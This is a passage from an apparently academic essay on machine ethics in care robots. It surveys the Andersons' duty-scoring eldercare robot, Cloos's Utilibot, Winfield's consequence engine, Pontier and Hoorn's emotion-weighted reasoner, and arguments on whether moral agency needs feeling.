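- it is time for a medication reminder, the robot has given one, or the patient has refused the medicine
- she has been immobile for too long, the robot has tried to engage her, or there is no interaction
- the robot has warned her, or she has ignored the warning

A program called a decision tree converts the perceptions into scores by working through a series of such questions. The ethicist supplied example situations with their scores, and the tree generalises from them. Ten perceptions allow 1,024 combinations. Many are impossible, but too many remain for anyone to want to score each by hand.

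The tree's output is a table of six actions against seven duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from 2017, give this one:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
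| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers suit a moment when a reminder has just fallen due. Only reminding keeps the robot's commitment, and every other action breaks it.

The robot now uses the principle to compare the actions in pairs. In the version that Liao and colleagues reproduce, the principle has ten clauses, each of which sets seven minimum differences between the two actions' scores. Reminding scores 2 higher than charging on commitments, 2 lower on readiness and the same on everything else. Under one clause, an action ranks above another if it is at least 1 ahead on commitments, no more than 3 behind on readiness, no more than 2 behind on good, and not behind on harm or immobility. Reminding meets these conditions,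 so it ranks above charging.

The same clause also ranks reminding above the other four actions. Seeking a task comes closest to beating it, because it does some good and reminding does none, and the difference of −2 is the most the clause allows. Under none of the ten clauses can an action win when it is 2 behind on commitments, so nothing outranks reminding. The robot therefore reminds the patient, as on the slides. Comparing the remaining pairs puts seeking a task second, followed by charging, engaging, warning and notifying.

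Suppose that she refuses the medicine while the robot's battery is full. In Liao and colleagues' table for this situation, warning and notifying score +1 for minimising harm, and all the other actions score −1. A clause that gives harm priority therefore ranks these two above the rest. Notifying violates her autonomy more (−2 against −1), so warning comes first, and the robot tells her that it will notify the overseer if she keeps refusing. This design is gentler than EthEl's, which went straight from a refused reminder to an email, because she learns what will happen and can still change her mind.

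In another respect the robot is cruder than EthEl, which used the doctor's figures for how much harm a missed dose would do and how soon. None of the robot's ten perceptions records which medicine the patient has refused, or why. The overseer's initial input might keep a vitamin off the reminder schedule altogether, but once it is on the schedule, refusing it leads to the same scores as refusing a heart drug. The robot represents harm and compares it with autonomy, yet it could still fail the pill-swapping test, which was meant to expose devices that follow a fixed rule, because its harm score depends on whether the patient refuses a medicine and not on how much harm the refusal would do.

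### Citing the clause and the cases

GenEth links every clause of a principle to the cases that satisfy it, and the Andersons want robots to use these links to justify their actions. If a robot notifies the overseer that a patient has refused a heart drug, it can cite the Harm clause and then the case behind it, in which ethicists judged notifying right because the patient would be harmed without her medicine. The patient who refused the drug can then object that her case is different.

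Liao and colleagues write that the existing version of the eldercare robot cannot explain why it takes an action, because much of what it relies on is only implicit in the program. They supply a method for turning the robot's ranking of actions into arguments, but leave the link between the principle and the cases it came from to future work.

Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, based on the assumption that its moral consequences are acceptable. If the principle ranks another action higher, that ranking counts as an attack on the assumption. The robot can justify an action if the argument for it survives. When the patient refuses her medicine, only the argument for warning survives. The argument for charging fails because preventing harm, even if it somewhat limits her autonomy, ranks above keeping the robot ready.

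Liao and colleagues prove that the surviving actions are always the ones that the robot's ranking puts first. This rules out a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the robot's choice. However, the explanation takes the scores as given. A patient who wanted to know why her refusal counts as −1 for harm would have to ask about the decision tree, and ultimately about the examples that the ethicist supplied for it.

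### How often ethicists agreed

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the program's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the program's. The questions covered medication reminders, whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, search and rescue, and when a car should take control from its driver.

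About 60% of the questions came from cases on which the team had trained the principles, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. That is still high, though if each question offered only two actions, guessing would produce about 50% agreement. A majority of the five agreed with the system on all 28 questions, and all five did on 17.

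They disagreed most about whether to try again to change a patient's mind, the question MedEthEx was built to answer. Anderson and Anderson play down this disagreement because they think nobody is likely to leave such a sensitive matter to a machine. They also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Their approach is therefore limited to easier questions, which may not always include what to do when an old woman refuses her medicine.

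The test supports the behaviour reading for the principles, at least on short written dilemmas. It compares only verdicts, so an ethicist could agree with the system for reasons that the system doesn't represent. It also came before the 2018 robot, so it doesn't measure how well that robot's perceptions and decision tree score its actions during a real evening. The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise the agreement. They are probably right, but the test would then be worse at revealing features that GenEth lacks.

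### A care robot with a teacher

Another approach lets the robot keep collecting verdicts after it has started work. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) imagine Hal, a robotic assistant in a care home, which consults a human teacher called Robin whenever it gets a new kind of request. A resident, Carla, asks Hal to fetch her insulin from another resident, Dave. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, because if he is, taking his insulin could harm him.

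From six labelled examples, the program learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless it has information that the person is not diabetic. It expresses the rule in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a conclusion can depend on what the program has not established. So if Hal has no information about Dave's health, it does not take his insulin.

Six more examples produce a rule against helping residents to go out when they have COVID-19. When Sara later asks for help getting to the gym, Hal's memory contains her positive test from two days earlier, so it refuses and gives the reason. The learned rule applies only if the resident is infected at the time of the outing, so Hal must also assume that Sara is still infected.

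The insulin rule mentions diabetes and the verdict "unethical", but not harm or Robin's reason for the verdict. If Hal learned that Dave was not diabetic, the rule would not prohibit taking his insulin without asking him. Carla's need, however urgent, isn't part of the rule either. Hal thus stores moral verdicts without the considerations behind them, which puts it closer to Moor's implicit agents than the Andersons' robot is, even though Hal learns on the job. Hal's rules also only prohibit actions, whereas the Andersons' principle selects the best available action and so can send the robot to help someone.

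Dyoub and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and say a shortage of training examples is one of their main difficulties. The Andersons' own robot seems to have had no direct successor. The newest projects on their list are about computational ethics in general and public opinion in policy decisions.

### Recharging as a duty

The robot in Anderson and Anderson's imagined care home gives charging its batteries a moral score, as it does reminding and warning. It charges out of a duty to maintain itself. In their healthcare paper, the Andersons contend that even a machine's choice between staying awake and going to sleep has an ethical side, because staying awake uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

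The robot they built has a duty to maintain readiness instead, which is easier to defend. A robot with a flat battery can't give reminders, and a nurse who turns up for a night shift without having slept has arguably let her patients down. On this view, charging matters morally because somebody needs the robot, and only to that extent.

The scores do not follow that reasoning closely. When the patient refuses her medicine and the battery is full, charging still gets +1 for readiness, while reminding and engaging get −1. Liao and colleagues also give the scores for a refusal with a low battery. On readiness, charging then scores 3 more than seeking a task, which satisfies one clause, but seeking a task scores 2 more on good, which satisfies another. Each action outranks the other, which by their definition means neither is preferable. Warning still ranks first, so the robot warns before it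 charges.

Labelling a score "duty" does not make the choice it guides a moral one. A robot vacuum cleaner also returns to its dock when its power runs low, and nobody considers that a moral choice. The label "harm" doesn't make a choice moral either, but the harm score changes when a patient refuses a medicine, which can affect how her life goes, whereas the readiness score mostly tracks a battery. A due reminder makes charging a moral matter, but charging in an empty room is housekeeping, even if the robot ranks it by the same ten clauses. A single ranking is still useful in practice because it lets a patient's needs interrupt the charging at any time.

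The eldercare robot decides on moral criteria under the representation reading wherever its scores stand for something that matters to the patient, but it does not do so under the understanding reading.

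## Robots that compute harm and emotion but feel neither

In the Andersons' robots, people supply the figures for harm, either a doctor who enters how much damage a missed dose would do or an ethicist who scores example situations. Other researchers have wanted the machine to estimate harm itself, from a patient's blood pressure or from a simulation of where she is about to step. A Dutch team added simulated emotions to the calculation. These designs raise the new objection that a machine that has never been hurt may be unable to judge that hurting somebody is wrong.

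### The Utilibot

Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian adviser, relied on its user's guesses about how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring. Misselhorn points out that a user who stands to gain from an action may underestimate how much it harms other people. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a household robot that would take measurements instead. He presents a design but reports no working machine.

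The roboticist Rodney Brooks had admitted that robots cannot perceive anything as abstract as "harm", so they cannot obey Isaac Asimov's fictional first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Cloos therefore replaced harm with quantities that a sensor can measure. Brooks's robots behaved intelligently with simple controllers and little high-level reasoning, and Cloos hoped that a robot could similarly begin to act ethically without perceiving ethical principles.

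The robot's owner would wear a device that transmits her heart's electrical activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. She would also fill in a long medical questionnaire. Four modules would use this information.

1. The User Network estimates the state of her health. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links causes and effects by probabilities and updates them as readings arrive. If she has high blood pressure, her heart trace changes and she reports numbness, the estimated probability of a stroke goes up.
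2. The Environment Network does the same for her home. It holds figures such as the probability of a fall on a wet floor, and maps the places where accidents are likely.
3. The Decision Network combines the two estimates, adds the actions open to the robot, and gives each possible outcome a value between −1000 (death) and +1000 (ideal vital signs).
4. The Wellnet Planner chooses the action. Because one action affects what the robot can do next, it works out the best action for every state the robot might enter, and not only for the present one.

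One of Cloos's examples is mopping the floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can mop the kitchen at noon or at two o'clock, when its owner naps. At noon there is a 30% chance that she will cross the wet floor and a 5% chance that she will fall if she does, so the risk of a fall is 1.5%. A fall has a value of −600, and a clean floor is worth +5 to her health, so mopping at noon has an expected value of 0.015 × (−600) + 5 = −4. During her nap the chance of her crossing is 2%, so the risk of a fall is 0.1% and the expected value is 0.001 × (−600) + 5 = 4.4. Leaving the floor dirty is worth 0, so the robot mops at two. Cloos would also let the robot ask her whether she is about to use the kitchen. If her "no" reduced the chance of her crossing to 2%, mopping at noon would be as good as mopping at two.

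Cloos rejects the objection that a utilitarian machine could never finish counting consequences, because utilitarianism states what makes an action right and need not be the method for choosing one. A robot can choose the action with the highest expected value, using the consequences for which it has probabilities.

The scale is a more serious problem. Biology doesn't fix most of its values, though Cloos thinks the scale avoids arbitrariness because biology does fix the ideal blood pressure and the temperature that kills. He suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F (40°C). If the robot had to choose between letting such a fever run its course and giving a drug that kills with probability *p* and otherwise restores perfect health, the drug's expected value would be 1000 − 2000*p*, which is above −800 whenever *p* is below 0.9. The robot would therefore accept an 85% risk of killing its owner to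 spare her a fever. To bring the acceptable risk down to 1%, someone would have to give the fever a value of +980, when perfect health is 1000. Choosing that value requires a moral judgment about how much risk of death is acceptable to avoid a fever, which can't be derived from her temperature.

The scale also doesn't measure what the person wants. Unlike the Andersons' eldercare robot, the Utilibot would distinguish a vitamin from a heart drug, because missing them affects health differently. But if a man refused an antibiotic on religious grounds, it would register only the danger to his vital signs, and it would keep pressing him as long as doing so improved his predicted health. Cloos planned a second version that would also count pleasure and pain. That robot might register the man's distress at being pressed, but his right to refuse doesn't depend on whether he is distressed.

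Misselhorn calls the approach user-centred utilitarianism. Utilitarians normally count everyone's welfare equally, but the first Utilibot would count only its owner's, so it would ignore the harm to a visitor who slipped on the wet floor. Misselhorn thinks this restriction is defensible for a robot that looks after one person at home, because that person's family and friends can usually look after themselves. She objects more strongly to the constant recording of sensitive data. Cloos never considers privacy, which Misselhorn regards as arguably part of autonomy, and his scale would register a loss of privacy only if being watched raised the owner's blood pressure.

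### A robot that simulates before it moves

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, thought until 2014 that nobody could build an ethical robot. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) explains that he changed his mind by thinking about a person who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander who stops her needs both good will and the ability to predict where she is going. Engineers could already predict a robot's behaviour by testing its program in a simulator before running it on the real machine. Winfield proposed that the robot itself run a simulator of itself and the people nearby while it moves. He calls this a consequence engine.

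In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), the engine takes the positions and headings of the robot and the person every half second, simulates the next ten seconds for each action the robot could take, and scores the danger to both from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to test about 30 actions. The paper illustrates the scoring with four actions.

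| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a safe action. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which is unpleasant for her but much better than falling into the hole.

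In his 2025 talk, Winfield also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. This rule selects the same action here, since ahead right totals 8 and every other action totals at least 10. But if the collision would wreck the robot, ahead right would total 14, and a robot that went by the total would stand still and let her fall. Under the 2014 rule it would still save her, so a robot that looks after people should presumably follow that rule.

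The experiments used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a "hole" that existed only in software. One e-puck, called A, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. On its own, A steered round the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and cut across H's path. In every run, H swerved to avoid a collision and so missed the hole.

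A relied on a motion-tracking system for each robot's position and a laptop to run the simulations, and the researchers had entered the location of the hole beforehand. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four further experiments in which a humanoid robot with a similar "ethical layer" protected a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, from harm.

### Two people heading for the hole

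In the third trial with the e-pucks, two stand-ins for humans headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved both of them in 3 and only one in 16. It saved neither in the other 14, according to Create Digital, an engineering magazine.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in slightly before the other, and A was already on its way. When the two seemed equally endangered, A started towards one, recalculated half a second later, turned towards the other, and arrived too late for both. The 58% therefore mainly reflects how uneven the starts were.

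The engine keeps no memory from one half second to the next. This helped in the single rescues, because each new calculation corrected the errors of the last, but with two people in danger it kept A from committing to either.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering convenience. This seems too cautious when two people are in exactly equal danger. Most moral theories would permit saving either one, and it is hard to think of any that recommends saving neither. A nurse who sees two patients slipping grabs one of them. But they were right to want an ethicist for cases where the two people's situations differ, because a rule of sticking to one's first choice could go wrong there. For example, the robot might set off towards someone it could not reach and pass someone it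 could.

The engine also represents only physical danger. If an old man knew the risk and still wanted to take the steep steps down to the garden, the robot would get in his way every time, because the table doesn't include his wish to go.

### An ethical zombie that reasons about ethics

According to the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield attributes his robot's ethical behaviour to its programming, denies that it makes a choice, and calls it an "ethical zombie". He uses the same label in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), but also writes there that the robot can be said to be reasoning about ethics, which he thinks makes it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

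He can hold both views because they concern different levels of Moor's scheme. He uses "zombie" to mean that the robot isn't a full ethical agent. Its rules for minimising harm compel it to act as it does, and it cannot justify its choice afterwards. It is "reasoning about ethics" in the sense that it models the consequences of its possible actions, evaluates them, and chooses between them by a rule about harm to people.

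Winfield credits the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper with the argument for calling the robot ethical. She reasons that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that takes them into account is using one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered.

Winfield's two claims are consistent, but his robot barely qualifies as an explicit agent. Moor expected such an agent to resolve conflicts between principles, and Winfield's robot has only one principle. Moor also recommended judging robots by their justifications, and Winfield concedes that his robot can't give any. The Andersons' reminder robot does better on both points.

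Winfield has since come to doubt whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into real robots where safety is at stake. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he warns that unscrupulous people could tamper with a robot's ethics. He and a colleague had programmed a robot to wave its arms when a person headed for the wrong one of two buttons. They made this helpful robot competitive by changing a single line of the program, and aggressive by changing that line again.

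### Weighing duties by number

Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn of VU University Amsterdam wanted a moral reasoner for healthcare robots that could later work with a model of emotion. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012) describes their program, which uses the three duties from MedEthEx and gives each a fixed weight: 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for avoiding harm and 0.52 for doing good. For every action, the program stores a number between −1 and 1 for how far the action serves each duty, multiplies each number by the duty's weight and adds up the results.

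For example, a patient with an irrational fear of medicines refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him gets −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties, so its total is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal gets the same figures with the signs reversed, for a total of −0.76, so the program recommends trying again.

Pontier and Hoorn tested the program on six cases from the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, whose views were also a source of verdicts for MedEthEx. They reported the following totals.

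| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.8 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 0.76 | 1.70 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| Relief of virus symptoms, false rumour | −0.26 | 0.26 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial of the cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
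| Surgery for a facial growth, depression | 0.04 | −0.04 | Try again |

The program's decisions matched the experts' every time, but only because Pontier and Hoorn had added a rule that gives an action a bonus of 2 if it serves autonomy to the maximum. Without the bonus, accepting the religious man's refusal of a life-saving drug would total about −0.3, and the program would press him to take it.

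Such a rule was needed because, as in MedEthEx, no single set of weights could produce both the chemotherapy and religious verdicts. Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that the religious case supports the Andersons' doubts about fixed weights. Their bonus serves the same purpose as the Full autonomy rule.

The program's six matches out of six show that a short formula can reproduce these verdicts, but give little idea of how it would do on other cases. Pontier and Hoorn set the weights to reflect a consensus in medical ethics, then compared the results with verdicts from the same consensus. The surgery case was also close. If the weight for benefit had been below 0.5 instead of 0.52, the program would have left the patient's growth in place.

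Pontier and Hoorn themselves raise a further difficulty. A competent patient's request for euthanasia would get the same three figures as the religious refusal, so the program would presumably grant it, even though most doctors and legal systems distinguish letting a patient die from killing him.

### What adding emotion changed

The emotional half of the system is Silicon Coppélia, a program that simulates how people come to feel involved with someone or distant from them. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe the combination. For every possible action, the agent now calculates an expected satisfaction, which is a weighted sum of three figures:

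- the morality of the action, from the duties
- its usefulness for the agent's own goals
- how close it would bring the agent's simulated emotions to the levels it is set to prefer.

For the emotional figure, the program stores beliefs, for example that shoplifting leads to an excitement of 0.6. It combines this number with the agent's current excitement, since emotions take time to change, and compares the result with the preferred level. A smaller gap means a higher score.

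Pontier and colleagues tested the system on two well-known dilemmas. In the Trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would throw the switch but would not push the stranger. The moral reasoner alone could not reproduce this difference, because both dilemmas are a choice between five lives and one. Pontier and colleagues think people react more strongly to the stranger because he is standing close by.

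An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the emotional figure. In both dilemmas, acting has a morality of 0.6 and doing nothing 0.4. The example leaves out the agent's own goals and gives morality a weight of 0.7 and emotion 0.3. The agent prefers to have no distress, and its expected distress is 0.2 if it does nothing, 0.3 if it throws the switch and 0.9 if it pushes the stranger. The emotional scores are therefore 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Throwing the switch totals 0.63 and pushing totals 0.45, compared with 0.52 for doing nothing, so the agent throws the switch but doesn't push the stranger.

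With emotion added, the system gave the same answers as most people. That makes it a better model of human decisions, but not necessarily a better decision-maker. If pushing the stranger is wrong, it is wrong because of what it does to him, whereas the agent refrains because pushing would move its own emotional state away from the preferred level. A nurse who avoided a dying patient because he upset her would be acting for the same kind of reason.

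In a later study, Pontier and colleagues asked 153 people how likely they were to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios. They fitted the system to half of the answers and used it to predict the other half. The full model, with moral, rational and emotional factors, predicted best. Again, the system predicted people's choices, including ones they ought not to make.

The project also produced a better account of autonomy, which does not depend on emotion. MedEthEx leaves the health worker to judge whether a decision is fully autonomous. Moral Coppélia calculates a patient's autonomy from six figures. It multiplies together her information, her mental capacity and her reflection on her values, then multiplies the result by a weighted average of her physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. A patient with no information therefore has no autonomy, however clearly she thinks,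 and one who scores 0.8 on each of the first three factors gets only 0.51 for their product. Pontier and colleagues report that the system's decisions agreed with Dutch court verdicts in medical cases. Some of those verdicts allowed short-term coercion to restore a patient's ability to decide for herself.

Pontier and Hoorn would use emotion only in some systems. In a system that advises doctors, they want the moral calculation to determine the advice. In a companion robot, they would give that calculation somewhat less weight, partly because people often like characters who are a little naughty. The lower weight may be harmless when the robot is telling jokes, but it may not be if the same robot also manages medication.

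Emotion can enter the calculation in a more promising way if the emotional figure depends on the patient's state and not on the robot's comfort. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson imagines a robot, SAM, helping a distressed woman, Patty, who doesn't want her medicine. A fixed rule forbids SAM to manipulate her by crying or threatening to shut itself down until she takes it. SAM can still reason with her, or listen and show concern. Wilson's model increases the value of some outcomes by an "empathy multiplier", so SAM may choose to listen even though this makes Patty less likely to take the pill on time. The model correlated highly with human judgements of trolley problems, but when Wilson wrote, he had not yet evaluated it on a robot helping someone with her medicine.

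### The argument that moral agency needs feeling

SAM's empathy is a number by which the program multiplies other numbers. Many people would say that this is what is wrong with it, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz defends a version of that view in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz argues that neither a zombie nor an algorithm can be a moral agent, because neither has experiences.

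In her view, nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. For an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at best items on a list, each with a number for its importance. She argues that a being without feelings cannot value anything and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. Her description fits Pontier and Hoorn's program very well, because it assigns its values an importance of 1, 0.74 and 0.52.

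*In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow, is about care rather than moral agency. It argues that old people need company, affection and somebody's concern, and that these needs arise in almost every task of looking after them. Robots cannot meet these needs because they have no concern for anyone and no experience of illness or death. The Sparrows also expect that care providers short of money would use robots to reduce human contact, even if the robots only did the chores. They consider it unethical to replace real company with an imitation.

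In reply to the demand that machines have feelings, the Andersons argue that a machine must take people's suffering into account but can do so without suffering itself. They add that emotions often stop people from doing what they know is right. A robot will not lose its temper with a patient who rings the bell every ten minutes, as a tired carer might.

In *Moral Appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that present robots have no emotions, and that a robot which only followed rules would be rather like a psychopath. But people cannot look into one another's minds either, so they go by faces, voices and behaviour, and human morality relies on these appearances. Coeckelbergh concludes that a robot that gave the right appearance of emotion might be "quasi-moral", and that the appearance may be what matters when people live with such a robot.

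These authors are partly addressing different questions, which are whether feeling is necessary for judging what is right, for being motivated to do it, or for the relationship between a carer and the person she looks after.

### Feeling and moral judgement

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can still judge that it is wrong to burn a child. Véliz could answer that these people have known fear, grief or humiliation and can understand pain by comparison. That is plausible, but it makes the requirement much weaker. A judge of harm would need to have felt something bad, but not the harm in question, just as nurses can treat heart attacks without having had one.

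A robot doesn't meet even this weaker requirement. But it isn't clear what experience would add to the robot's verdict. Working out that a heart drug matters more than a vitamin takes medical knowledge, whereas experience seems to contribute an understanding of why harm matters. So Véliz's argument shows that a robot without feelings can't make moral judgements if "judgement" includes that understanding, but not if it means reaching a verdict by weighing moral considerations.

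Research in psychology partly supports her view. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) describe a prominent account on which genuine moral disapproval comes partly from a strong negative feeling, and *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) holds that reason and feeling both contribute to moral judgement, in varying degrees. If so, a robot that prints "this would be wrong" does not disapprove in the way people do. But these accounts describe how people reach moral judgements, and they don't rule out a robot reaching them in another way.

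Psychopaths, who have little empathy or guilt, are the closest human comparison to such robots. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The evidence is mixed, since James Blair found in 1995 that psychopaths in prison distinguished less sharply between moral wrongs and breaches of convention. Psychopaths also have some feelings, so they are an imperfect model for a machine that has none.

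### Feeling and moral motivation

If psychopaths know what is right and don't do it, then feeling may matter chiefly for motivation. Feeling clearly helps motivate people, but a robot doesn't need sympathy to act, because its program sends the highest-ranked action directly to the motors. Misselhorn notes that artificial agents have no weakness of will, emotional distress or self-interest to hold them back. Winfield's robot will leave its route to intercept someone as reliably the hundredth time as the first.

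Véliz would object that a robot can be set in motion without having a moral motive. The robot intercepts the person because its program minimises a number, and it would maximise the same number if programmed to. Winfield's experience is good evidence for this, because nothing in the robot resisted when a line of its code was altered. A nurse who was told to start hurting her patients would probably be horrified, and her horror would be a reason to trust her. History gives many examples of people who were made to lose their sympathy for others, but this is usually harder than changing a line of code.

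So a machine can act on its verdict without feeling. Feeling does seem to help keep a person acting morally when someone wants her to stop, and a robot would need some other protection, such as locks on its software. Whether a motive can be moral without feeling depends again on whether acting for a moral reason requires understanding, and the argument from sentience largely assumes the answer rather than proving it.

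### Feeling and care

The argument is strongest where it concerns care as a relationship. The old woman with the pill may want her medicines managed properly and her refusals respected, and a robot could perhaps do that. She may also want somebody to care whether she lives or dies, and the Sparrows are right that none of the machines described here would. The Utilibot would call an ambulance for her, but it would feel no sorrow if she died.

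Coeckelbergh's reply has some force, because good nurses also put on a cheerful face when they are tired, and patients are often grateful for it. But people value the appearance largely because they take it as a sign of real feeling. If a patient learned that her nurse of ten years had felt nothing for her, she would think she had lost something, even though the nurse had done nothing differently. A robot's owner could avoid that disappointment by knowing from the start what the robot is. She might still enjoy its company, as people enjoy novels, but she would not be relying on its appearance of feeling in the way Coeckelbergh says people rely on one another's.

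A robot's lack of feeling doesn't settle whether it can decide on moral criteria. A surgeon who feels nothing for his patients can still weigh their wishes against the risks of an operation and make the right decision, though they may want someone else to sit with them afterwards.

The Utilibot would meet the representation reading for harm to health if somebody built it. Winfield's robot meets the representation reading for physical danger. It also meets the behaviour reading when one person needs rescue, but not reliably when two do. Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner meets both readings for three duties in six textbook cases. None of these systems meets the understanding reading.

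## A care system that learns its user's moral values

The Andersons' robots, the Utilibot and Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner apply the same standard to every patient. If two women refuse the same drug in the same circumstances, they get the same response, even if one would hate to have her doctor told and the other would be grateful. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) outlined a home care system that would learn how its user ranks her values. She wrote that nobody had yet carried out such an approach, and her 2024 article, which develops the idea further, still presents it as a proposal.

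### Objections to ethics experts

Misselhorn's design grew out of her dissatisfaction with how the Andersons obtained their principles. Ross had relied on the moral intuitions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", whereas the Andersons turned to professional ethicists. Misselhorn doubts that ethics has experts in the way other fields do. Everyone has to handle moral questions in daily life, and it is unclear what would entitle an ethicist to make binding decisions for someone else.

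To support this, she cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked why careful and reasonable people still disagree about morality. He listed several causes, which he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently, partly because they have led different lives. Moral concepts are often vague, and sometimes people must give up one value to protect another. For example, two sensible people may agree that a bathroom camera would detect falls but be humiliating, and still disagree about whether to install one.

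Misselhorn concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, though, like Rawls, she does not conclude that moral questions have no right answers. She thinks this right has special weight when a decision mainly affects the person making it, as is often the case in home care. She therefore considers it paternalistic for a group of ethicists to settle what matters in looking after the old woman without asking her. The Andersons have more recently worked on taking account of public opinion, but in Misselhorn's view this only adds the majority's opinion to the experts'.

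She also finds the three duties too coarse. Physical health and peace of mind both count as benefit, though a treatment can improve one and harm the other. Dignity, company, play and privacy have no clear place in the scheme, and she doubts that anyone can turn them all into numbers and weigh them against one another. Finally, the finished rule is the same for everybody. An ethicist can add new duties to GenEth, but a patient who cares more about her privacy than most people do has no way to teach the resulting robot that.

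### The case for the experts

Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. This is a fair answer to the general point about disagreement, since disagreement about euthanasia doesn't imply disagreement about a forgotten heart drug. Ethicists do disagree about the machines themselves. TU Delft describes a survey in which Andreia Martinho and colleagues asked ethicists about artificial moral agents, including whether anyone should develop them, and identified five main perspectives. But ethicists could still agree about when a reminder robot should remind someone, even if they disagree about whether to build it.

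A better defence is that a rule made by experts need not impose the experts' own values. The ethicists behind MedEthEx presumably did not share the religious beliefs of the man who refused an antibiotic, but they still judged that the health worker should accept his refusal. Their rule protects him from people who think they know better. Misselhorn's position also rests on a general moral principle that no user chose, namely that a competent person should decide how others look after her. She defends it as an expert would, with arguments from political philosophy.

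So she needs moral expertise too, at least to establish who should decide. Her objection is much stronger against experts who also decide how much a particular woman should mind being watched. An ethicist can explain why privacy matters but has no way of knowing how much of it this woman would give up to reduce her risk of lying on the floor all night. The woman probably knows, or could work it out.

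### From a list of values to a profile

Misselhorn takes her basic list of values from the capabilities approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well someone's life is going by what she is able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat and has decided not to. The approach holds that people have a moral claim to certain capabilities, such as life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of their senses and minds, and the chance to form their own idea of a good life.

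This gives the system several distinct values from the start, so unlike the Utilibot, it doesn't have to translate everything into health. Misselhorn adds that people value the same capabilities differently at different ages. A forty-year-old designer can't easily anticipate what will matter to him at eighty-five, so somebody has to ask people who already need care what matters to them.

Researchers would first use interviews and focus groups to find out which values old people consider important in care and what they mean by them. One difficulty is what Nussbaum calls adaptive preferences, wishes that poverty, oppression or other bad conditions have deformed. An old man may say he needs nothing because he has come to believe he is useless and deserves nothing. Misselhorn proposes that ethicists discuss such views with the participants, though the ethicists no longer make the final decision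 in her design.

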